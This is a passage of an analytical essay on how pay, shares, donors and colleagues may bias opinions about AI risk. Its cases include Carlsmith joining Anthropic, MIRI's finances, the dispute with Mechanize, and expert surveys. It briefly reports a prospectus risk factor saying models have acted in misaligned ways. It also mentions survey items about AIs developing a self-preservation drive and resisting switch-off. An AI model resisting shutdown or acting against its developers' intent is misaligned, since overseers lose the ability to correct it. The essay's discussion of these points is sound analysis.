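No experiment has randomly given people shares in an AI company, but economists have run close equivalents with other stakes. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They randomly assigned one participant in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant. Each participant privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

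When participants learned their role before reading the evidence, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same incentives by the time they made their predictions, so the difference must come from how people read evidence once they have a side.

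The roles were assigned at random, so different starting beliefs can't explain the result. The effect was also large even though each pair was bargaining over only about $10 in real money. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the role. A student who plays the plaintiff may want to win even if she gains nothing by it, so the result doesn't show that the distortion grows in proportion to the money at stake.

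*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review covering the drug and device industries, combined studies that had compared trials with and without funding from the manufacturer. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 independent trials reported this, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

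The sponsored trials were no worse on most standard measures of quality, so sloppy or dishonest work can't easily explain the difference. Manufacturers may instead compare their product with a weak alternative, choose a convenient outcome to measure, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. They may also put more money into products that are better, which would make part of the difference legitimate.

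An AI company could influence alignment research in similar ways, since it decides which methods to test, on which models, and which results to publish. An outside reader might then find nothing wrong with any single paper and still get too optimistic a picture from all of them together. The ratio of 1.27 doesn't carry over to alignment, though. There is more room for bias in alignment research because researchers disagree about whether they can learn anything about much more capable models by testing today's, while in a drug trial patients either recover or don't, which limits how far a sponsor can distort the result. On the other hand, AI companies also publish alarming results about their own models, and a drug manufacturer rarely gains by doing the same with its products.

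### Carlsmith's precautions

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He had spent about seven years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Before he started the new job, he described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* how he thought it might distort his judgement or the way he expressed it.

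| Distortion he expected | His precaution | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues change his views | He had already published his main views, and plans to keep talking to people who disagree | He won't rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions |
| Salary and shares make him less willing to harm the company's business | He will arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall | He still gains if the company succeeds |
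| He becomes less able to speak in public | He needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic | Informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time |
| People take his move as an endorsement | He published a list of his disagreements with the company | Some will see an endorsement anyway |

The bargaining experiment supports the first precaution. Carlsmith read and wrote about AI risk for years before he had a stake in Anthropic, like the participants who learned their role after reading the evidence. Their predictions still differed by about $7,000, compared with $18,500 for participants who knew their role beforehand. Carlsmith has no such protection for evidence he sees after joining. His published views will at least let other people notice if he changes his mind, and he will have to explain why.

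Carlsmith thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working through the best plan he knew of made him more pessimistic. His impression was that he was "substantially more worried" about misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, among both its leaders and its staff. Pay may have made existing staff more optimistic, which would explain the difference, but hiring could also have produced it, and Carlsmith was judging the median from outside the company. His own hiring is evidence that Anthropic hires people who think the danger is extreme.

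A critic commenting on Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking shares in his employer at all. The critic argued that someone whose job includes judging Claude's character should make sure he won't personally lose a fortune if he concludes that more training or deployment would be unsafe. Carlsmith already owned other AI stocks, but the critic thought shares in his employer created a much worse conflict of interest, because staff have more influence over their own company's value.

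An Anthropic employee who owned shares in the company replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions. The employee had argued internally for steps that would cost Anthropic money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. They had also made a binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity. The pledged shares still gave the employee an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but so did the much larger fortunes of colleagues who supported the same causes. The employee thought that social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more than the shares do, and that even choosing between living in Berkeley and San Francisco probably has ten times the effect.

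Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. This is a strong reply because motivated reasoning is unconscious by definition. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical, and listed other sources of bias in the same job, including having a stable, high-status position, not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings and enjoying being part of an inner circle. The claim that shares contribute only a tiny part of the total bias still rests on introspection.

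Even if colleagues matter more than money, that is hardly a reason to keep the money. Another commenter concluded instead that staff should refuse shares and also have a plan for dealing with their friends' influence. They said pessimists need such a plan too, but thought it reasonable to expect more of people whose product might destroy the world.

Carlsmith took the criticism seriously in a later reply. He said that shares could bias what a person believes or make it costly to act on an accurate belief, and he hoped to avoid both. But he would not casually turn down so much money, which he could donate, use to support his family or spend on independent work later. He kept the shares for the time being and said he might give them up if his role or the situation changed. He also worried that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, talented researchers who cared about money might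 choose capabilities work instead.

### What colleagues contribute

People inside the companies describe social pressure in more detail than financial incentives, but the pressure doesn't always favour optimism about alignment. Coxon told interviewers that colleagues at Anthropic had used the phrases "crunch time" and "endgame" and thought the next year or two would decide humanity's fate. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Someone who often hears such talk might become more frightened of AI and more convinced that Anthropic had to build it first.

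Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, critics had similarly told him that its culture encouraged groupthink and too much confidence that the company would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflicted. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to see for himself. He also acknowledged that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic could make people think alike and discourage them from criticising the company, and that by joining he was adding to the problem.

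leogao's description of OpenAI suggests a limit to how far colleagues can shape opinion across an entire company. The staff had roughly doubled every year while he worked there, and new arrivals from Google and Amazon formed small communities that kept their old habits. People can work next to each other for years without settling their disagreements about extinction. The influence of colleagues may therefore be stronger within a team of ten than across thousands of employees, and a study that compared companies as wholes would miss much of it.

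The effects of pay and colleagues are also difficult to separate, because a new employee gets both at once. People who change teams within a company would give a cleaner comparison. If their views shifted towards those of the new team, their shares in the company couldn't be the cause. Researchers would again need to know what these people thought before the move.

### Warnings and actions that cost money

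AI companies and their staff warn that their own products might kill everyone, which they would rarely do if financial interest controlled what they said. Cynics reply that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is. One commenter on Carlsmith's post had seen this theory so often that they thought outsiders could no longer tell which statements served a company's interests.

Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of whether warnings of extinction attract investors, because a company writes a prospectus to sell shares and would naturally include such warnings if they helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and, in his view, plays the danger down a good deal. Coxon similarly said that executives and senior researchers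 tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private.

Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors in the filing, the first of which is that Anthropic's models have acted in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these disclosures are weak evidence of candour. The filing's brief treatment of extinction is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because lawyers favour conventional language in any prospectus. On balance, the filing still counts against the theory that warnings of extinction are a sales technique, at least when selling to investors.

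Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than warnings. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He counts this as a sign that its reluctance was genuine, although the company later changed course. He is wary of any argument for working there that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would require a large sacrifice, and warier still if doing so would cripple the company.

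On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. Making that promise required no sacrifice that day. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. A company that believes this would expect to lose a great deal from a long pause.

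A company loses less from a slowdown that binds every company than from stopping alone, because no rival moves ahead. RMF24 reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention in September 2026. According to a comment beneath Carlsmith's post, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A ban would probably reduce the value of their shares, so their signatures count against the view that pay determines opinion. But one signature does very little to make a ban happen, and signing may improve an employee's reputation among safety researchers.

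When a decision would lose money, who bears the loss matters as much as its size. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Hindustan Times estimates that each owns between 230 and 250 million shares. At $83 a share, a pause that reduced the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, although the pledges aren't binding. A founder who kept that pledge would personally lose about $400 million, and charities would lose the rest.

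The founders may barely notice such a loss. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, for around $250 million at the price Mint assumed, so they would still be extremely rich after any pause. An employee who had expected to buy a house next year might care more about a much smaller sum. The amount of money at stake is therefore a poor measure of how brave a decision is, or of how biased the person making it is likely to be.

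Companies can also have selfish reasons for caution. If a model has just caused a public accident, a pause may prevent lawsuits, new regulation or a second accident that would cost more than the delay. A decision to halt training is the strongest evidence of a company's beliefs when nothing embarrassing has happened, rivals have not paused, and the people who decided could expect to lose by it. Without those conditions, a company that cared only about its share price might also have halted training.

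### What staff are free to say

Opinions inside a company reach the public only if employees are free to express them. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

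Anthropic had also used secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith calls this bad, and reports that the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. He adds that an early public comment on Anthropic's behalf was misleading, and that its author later clarified it.

Such agreements make former employees seem less critical than they are, because satisfied ones have no criticism to withhold. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 50 of them think it is reckless, and 40 of those 50 sign a promise of silence. If everyone else speaks, the public hears 10 critics and 50 people who are content, so 17% of the speakers are critical, compared with half of those who left. Outsiders who didn't know about the agreements had no reason to correct for this. OpenAI's former staff were therefore probably more critical than they seemed to anyone who formed an impression from them before May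 2024.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has prohibited the largest AI developers from punishing staff who report a specific catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. It doesn't protect a pretraining engineer who says publicly that alignment is hopeless.

Current employees face looser limits. Carlsmith can write what he likes about AI in general if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic, but he tells its communications staff what he plans to write. Even so, he expected some friction. A company can also discourage its staff from speaking without forbidding it, for instance by offering interviews only to employees it trusts to be careful, and then outsiders will hear more from the cautious ones.

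Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon just after he had accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. This suggests that Anthropic employees can speak quite freely, at least if they are senior researchers whose dismissal would cause a scandal. A new employee two months away from receiving her first shares may not feel as free. Her silence could mean that she disagrees with Coxon, that she agrees but is waiting to say so, or that she hasn't thought much about the question.

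## Incentives of advocacy groups, donors and critics

An AI company can keep selling its products if its managers decide that alignment is easy, but a charity that warns about AI may have to close if its staff decide the same thing. Campaigners could therefore find it harder to change their minds than engineers do, even though they have far less money at stake. People who publicly dismiss the danger also have incentives, and a few of them stand to gain more than any campaigner.

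### How an advocacy group's view becomes fixed

Donors choose groups whose conclusions they share. Suppose ten groups start studying AI, five convinced that the danger is grave and five doubtful, and worried donors fund only the first five. A few years later, the other five have closed, and a newcomer finds only groups that agree the danger is grave. Nobody has lied, and the donors may have chosen correctly, but the agreement among the surviving groups mostly reflects what the donors already believed.

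People who work at a funded group build their skills and reputations around its message. A director who comes to doubt the danger has to tell her donors, persuade her board and perhaps lay off her friends, so she may wait until she is very sure. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the danger is grave, or odds of nine to one. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the danger is small as if it is grave would bring her to 50%. If she waits until she reaches 10% to announce a change of mind, the evidence has to be 81 times as likely. Until then, her organisation's public position stays the same even as her own confidence falls from 90% towards 10%.

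An advocacy group with a broad mission can more easily change its mind about how hard alignment is. MIRI is a useful example because US charities have to publish a yearly tax return. Its *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, which would still be worth doing if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. MIRI's work is less flexible than its mission, since the return describes a communications team that explains existential risks from AI to newcomers, policymakers and the public.

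### The dispute over MIRI and Mechanize

Mechanize is a San Francisco start-up that aims in the long term to automate all valuable work in the economy. In November 2025 its founders published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a long attack on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The founders objected that the book makes no testable predictions about present systems. They also argued that training shapes an AI's motives much more directly than evolution shaped ours, and that developers have made models safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. Defenders of the book reply that success with weak models doesn't help with the first system strong enough to resist correction.

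Readers can judge those arguments without knowing who pays anyone. But when someone posted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenters mostly discussed money. Nick Laing thought the arguments were reasonable, but found it hard to read them in good faith because the authors' business was to speed AI up. Yarrow Bouchard answered that the same logic would apply to MIRI, which, according to Bouchard, pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Bouchard thought that if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, the donations would probably stop, and their skills would be of little use elsewhere. Bouchard didn't believe that money had shaped anyone's views, but wanted to show how easily either side could make the accusation.

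The salary figures are accurate. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the charity's tax returns, lists 2024 pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares, not counting benefits.

| Year | Donations to MIRI | Spending | Net assets at year end | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5m | $6.1m | $8.6m | $147,697 | $128,290 |
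| 2020 | $7.6m | $7.7m | $9.6m | $149,829 | $129,935 |
| 2021 | $25.8m | $6.8m | $29.6m | $166,490 | $129,916 |
| 2022 | $1.6m | $5.3m | $23.8m | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $1.2m | $6.9m | $19.7m | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6m | $6.5m | $15.2m | $599,970 | $236,614 |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, the year after he published his "Death With Dignity" post, so the large salary can't explain the despair he had already expressed. In 2024 MIRI received $595,907 in donations, slightly less than it paid him. It covered most of its spending from savings, which would last about three more years at the same rate of spending. Donors who disliked a change of message therefore couldn't have ended his salary at once, although MIRI would eventually need their money.

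MIRI's donations also don't suggest that extreme pessimism helps fundraising. Its 2024 total is the lowest in the returns ProPublica summarises, which go back to 2010. But MIRI had almost $30 million at the end of 2021, so it may have asked for less.

Thomas Kwa, who had earned close to Soares's salary as "basically an unproductive intern at MIRI", thought $600,000 was not much for the AI industry. He put the starting salary of an OpenAI researcher who studies catastrophic risks at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. METR, a charity that measures what AI systems can do, offered up to $450,000 to a senior researcher. Another commenter, David T, objected that almost no comparable research job outside AI pays as well, so people on both sides have a financial reason to believe that AI is very important. He is probably right, but optimists and pessimists about alignment can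 both exaggerate how much AI matters.

Soares may have no financial reason to keep his opinion. He was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI and, according to one commenter, RobertM, could earn more by going back. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to judge. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize guessed that Yudkowsky could easily find work unrelated to AI risk that pays $600,000 a year, in which case he would lose no income by switching. If Bouchard is right and Yudkowsky's best alternative pays, say, $150,000, he would lose $450,000 a year. The returns include one person whose skills did transfer, Evan Hubinger, who earned about $150,000 at MIRI in 2022 and is now at Anthropic. But Hubinger is a technical researcher, so his career is weak evidence of what a writer known for one opinion could earn elsewhere.

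Kwa thought that if Mechanize succeeded, Barnett would probably become a billionaire. According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), the company had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million before Google opened talks about hiring some of its staff and licensing its technology. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that the deal under discussion was worth more than $1.5 billion. Google has since completed the deal, and Mechanize's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). If a founder with a 20% stake received 20% of $1.5 billion, he would get $300 million, or 500 times Yudkowsky's 2024 salary. He would need two-thirds of the company to become a billionaire at that price, so Kwa's forecast looks too high,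 but his comparison holds up well.

Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but argued that his views came first. He said he had expressed scepticism about AI risk in hundreds of comments, posts and conversations since at least 2023, and remembered no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before he did. This is the right kind of evidence, because it suggests that his opinions led him to Mechanize. Bouchard pointed out that Yudkowsky can say much the same, having formed his core views around 2005. But these histories don't show how either man has weighed the evidence that arrived after he acquired a stake.

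Barnett also argued that he could have kept quiet, and that writing essays is a poor way for him to get rich. He compared himself to billionaires who support higher taxes on themselves, which they can do because one person's advocacy hardly affects what they pay. This is a good reply to a charge of lying for profit, but a weaker one to a charge of motivated reasoning. If his opinion has almost no effect on what happens, being wrong does him almost no harm, so he is free to hold whichever belief makes his work feel worthwhile. A commenter called Nick K. similarly argued that people will make substantial sacrifices to keep a coherent story about themselves.

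Barnett thinks friends and colleagues influence opinions on AI far more than money does, and the Anthropic employee who defended owning company shares said the same. Bouchard thought the appeal of an all-embracing worldview often mattered more than money. If they are right, salaries are one of the less important sources of bias, though the easiest to check.

### Who bothers to write

Incentives also affect which arguments get written, so a reader can't escape their influence by ignoring the people involved and reading only the arguments. Someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake has a strong reason to spend months writing about it, and a charity may pay for that work, while someone who looks into the danger and decides it is small usually goes back to what they were doing before.

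Suppose 1,000 capable people study alignment, and 200 conclude that it is dangerously hard while 800 think it manageable. If 10% of the worried group write a careful essay but only 0.5% of the others do, there will be 20 essays arguing that alignment is dangerously hard and four arguing that it is manageable. A reader who counts essays would conclude that most people who studied alignment think it dangerously hard, even though 80% of them think it manageable.

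The worried side will probably also have the best essay. If quality follows the same bell curve on both sides, the best of 20 essays will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of four only about 1.0. Even a fair-minded reader who compares the strongest case on each side will therefore tend to conclude that alignment is harder than the full range of informed opinion suggests.

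The lack of a good rebuttal is weaker evidence that alignment is hard when people may not have looked for one. Suppose a thorough search would find a convincing rebuttal 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. A thorough search is then eight times as likely to find nothing if alignment is hard (80% versus 10%). But if there is only a one-in-three chance that anybody has searched, the chance of there being no rebuttal is about 93% if alignment is hard and 70% if it is easy, a ratio of only 1.3. Safety researchers may therefore be right that nobody has answered their arguments, even if this is only weak evidence that alignment is hard.

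The few sceptics who do write are an unusual sample. Many have another motive for writing, such as anger at the safety movement, political hostility or the fun of mocking strange ideas, and their tone often shows it. A newcomer may meet courteous professionals among the safety advocates and sneering amateurs among the sceptics, and wrongly take that as a sign of who is right. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer complains that the sceptics he has read are nearly all "lone voices at independent blogs or newsletters", and urges some ambitious young journalist to cover the subject because "There's a career to be made there." If he is right, the shortage of sceptics gives writers an incentive to become sceptics, and should partly correct itself.

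One objection is that careful writers on both sides are careful because they value the truth, and that paying an angry critic wouldn't make him a good one. Much of the early writing on AI risk also brought its writers neither money nor status, which counts against a purely financial explanation. But those writers thought the subject was urgent, and a relaxed sceptic lacks that motive.

An imbalance also doesn't show that the side that writes more is wrong. The scientists who warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer had more reason to write than people who thought the problem was minor, and the scientists were right. The imbalance can also disappear, as it did with climate change. On this theory, people who doubted climate change had little reason to write about it, but carbon taxes threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, and money then went to people who could argue the doubters'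 case. Strict AI regulation could likewise bring money to sceptics of AI risk. Readers would then get more rebuttals, though many would come from paid writers.

Some arguments for worrying also go unpublished. A researcher who has found an easy way to build a dangerous system has a strong argument that catastrophe is close, and an obvious reason not to publish it. People who rely on published arguments will then underestimate the danger. These unpublished arguments are mostly about how soon somebody could build such a system, so their absence lowers a reader's p(doom) more than her estimate of how hard alignment is. Withholding a way to defeat a safety method does lower her estimate of difficulty, because the method looks more reliable than it is.

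An AI company might also keep a training technique that makes its models more obedient secret because it is valuable, which would make alignment look harder than it is. Outsiders can't measure any of these omissions. On the question of how hard alignment is, the largest is probably the shortage of rebuttals, since the main reasons to think alignment is hard are not dangerous to publish and have been in print for years. A claim to have a decisive argument that can't be shared also deserves little credit, because someone without such an argument could make the same claim just as easily.

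### What sceptics stand to gain

Mechanize's funders include Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to Infobae. An investor who bought shares at the $500 million valuation would roughly triple his money at $1.5 billion if shareholders received the proceeds in proportion. He gains if customers trust AI to do people's jobs and governments don't prevent it, so he has an incentive to think that any danger is small or that developers can fix problems as they go. A campaigner's donors get no money back if her warnings are believed, so any bias they have comes more from identity and from not wanting to have wasted a gift.

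Founders may also find it convenient to believe that nobody could stop the technology anyway. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) attacks Mechanize for this sort of determinism, which he says excuses its holders from a hard choice. If full automation is inevitable, the people who build it bear little blame for the consequences and need no opinion about how hard alignment is. Drago has a stake too, as co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs. He argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others, which is a flattering belief for a founder who thinks he is building the right one. Campaigners for a halt also need to believe that people can choose, but none of these incentives show whether people actually can.

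Tenured academics are less exposed to these incentives than most people, because their salaries stay the same whether they find the danger large or small. Their grants and reputations are less secure. A professor who studies how today's algorithms discriminate against job applicants competes with AI safety researchers for funding, press coverage and ministers' attention, which gives her a reason to call extinction risk a distraction. Another may have told students for twenty years that present methods will never produce anything like human intelligence, and would be embarrassed if they did.

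The second professor doubts that powerful AI is coming, but could still think alignment would be extremely hard if it came. deBoer belongs roughly in this group, since he argues in his title that a necessary step in the disaster will not happen. It would be a mistake to quote such people as evidence that alignment is easy. Their claims can be tested sooner than claims about difficulty, because each new model either does or doesn't do what a sceptic said it couldn't. A sceptic who moves the limit every time a model passes it gives better evidence of bias than a researcher who has merely stuck to an untested view about superintelligence. So does a pessimist whose predicted disasters repeatedly fail to happen on time.

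### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech about why he is afraid of what his company makes. Clark (2025) describes signs that AI systems are aware of their situation as symptoms of something "fiendishly complex" that nobody can fully explain or predict, and calls this "inherently very scary". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

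The plausibility of Sacks's charge depends on how safety rules are written. If they cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion will hardly notice, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could go bankrupt. A large company could therefore profit from frightening politicians into passing such rules. But California's SB 53 applies only to the largest developers, so a company that supports such a law accepts a burden its smaller competitors don't share. Support for costly rules that apply to everyone would fit the accusation much better.

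Cynics make the other version of the charge, that talk of extinction advertises the technology. Bouchard described this theory in the Mechanize dispute. Bouchard accepted that people at AI companies probably have some bias towards talking about doom, but rejected the idea that anyone had invented the danger to attract investment. The order of events supports that rejection, since worries about AI risk played a part in the founding of OpenAI, when it had nothing to sell.

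The publicity theory also predicts that a company would try to impress customers by saying that its model is astonishingly powerful and that its engineers have it under control. Clark instead said that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside these systems, which could put off a bank thinking of buying one. Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence against the theory, because it said little about extinction when the company was trying to sell shares. So listeners have some reason to discount companies' claims about how capable their models are, but less reason to discount companies' admissions that they don't know how to control these models.

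A warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it. Clark's speech may have helped Anthropic recruit worried researchers or gain influence in Washington, whatever he intended. The accusers can benefit too. A venture capitalist who funds small AI companies would rather not have them regulated, so it suits him to believe that anyone who asks for regulation is acting in bad faith.

### People who changed their minds at a cost

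In the dispute over his salary, Yudkowsky argued from his own history that he would probably keep his job if he had to change direction again. He first ran MIRI, under an earlier name, to build powerful AI as fast as possible. In 2001 he decided that alignment might be a serious problem, and told the main donor who had been paying for the original plan. He also cited his public despair about technical work in the early 2020s.

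The 2001 reversal is impressive because he risked losing his main source of money without knowing whether others would replace it. But both times he became more worried about AI, so neither episode shows what MIRI's donors would do if he told them that alignment was easy. Kwa thought that many would stay if he moved on to a subtler problem, such as whether AI systems will still respect human rights in a million years, and that a less extreme position might even attract new donors, which is possible but untested.

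Yudkowsky said a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would feel free to speak his mind or change it. Bouchard doubted that money stops being an incentive above some fixed amount, and asked why, if it did, anyone would worry about the motives of AI executives, who are already rich. But Yudkowsky keeps the gift whatever he says about AI, whereas an unwelcome opinion can end a salary or lower the value of a founder's shares. The gift can't protect his worldwide reputation for predicting doom, though, which would be much harder to replace than lost income.

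Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, but he later grew alarmed about it. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. He was 75 and already famous, so he had little to lose by leaving, but his new opinion made his own achievements look worse. Barnett is the closest equivalent among the optimists. Before he had a company to defend, he spent years disputing AI risk with people who took it very seriously, and he says that the opinion of one's peers is the strongest pressure of all.

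## What surveys and forecasting panels show

A few people who changed their minds to their own disadvantage can't show us what a whole field believes, or why. Surveys reach many more people, but most record each person's views only once, which is rarely enough to separate the effects of selection, motive and knowledge on those views.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and members of the fellowship that most of the safety researchers came from. Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew eight technical terms, half of them from the safety literature.

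Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

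Correlated answers don't prove that there are two camps, though, because a smooth spread of opinion from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same correlations. Tall people tend to weigh more, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Most experts could likewise be somewhere in the middle.

People who knew the safety literature also worried more. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

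The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could have produced a correlation of that size by themselves. Suppose they average 3.5 on the 0-to-4 scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence, everyone else averages 1, the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, and familiarity is unrelated to concern within either group. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.22, because the safety researchers were so much less likely to call the risks overstated. The familiarity scores are invented, but they show that Field's correlation may be no evidence of how learning the idea affects an ordinary machine learning researcher.

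Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the ideas make people worry or people who already worry seek them out. One part of the survey could help show this, because Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text to read. Three of the texts were warnings, including an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If the arguments persuade people who didn't go looking for them, readers of the warnings should have become more concerned than readers of the Wired article.

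Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 respondents continued after the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading took them less than five minutes. The result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as somebody told them the basics, but a year of study might still have a large effect.

Field also warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The consent form mentioned an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material", so experts could easily guess the survey's topic.

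### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table combines figures from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and *FAQ* with figures from Portfolio's report on the latest survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

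| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

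These figures are closer to p(doom) than to alignment difficulty. The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A second version covers only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI, which is closer to difficulty, and a third covers only the next 100 years. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the median answer was 5% for the general question but 10% for one of the two narrower versions.

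A catastrophe of any kind is at least as likely as one particular kind. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording alone seems able to double the median. Two groups that answer differently worded questions may therefore not disagree, even if one gives twice the other's estimate.

Forecasts of progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are so far apart.

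People who think AI is a dead end rarely publish at NeurIPS, so a survey of researchers who do would be unrepresentative even if everyone answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers are not necessarily less worried about the danger, since a person who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more to fear.

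AI experts also expect more good from AI than other people do. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 17% of American adults. Selection, motive and knowledge would each produce this gap, so we can't use the poll to choose between them.

### People who don't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 answered, and about 10% did in 2024. If those who didn't answer were less worried about AI, the figures are too high.

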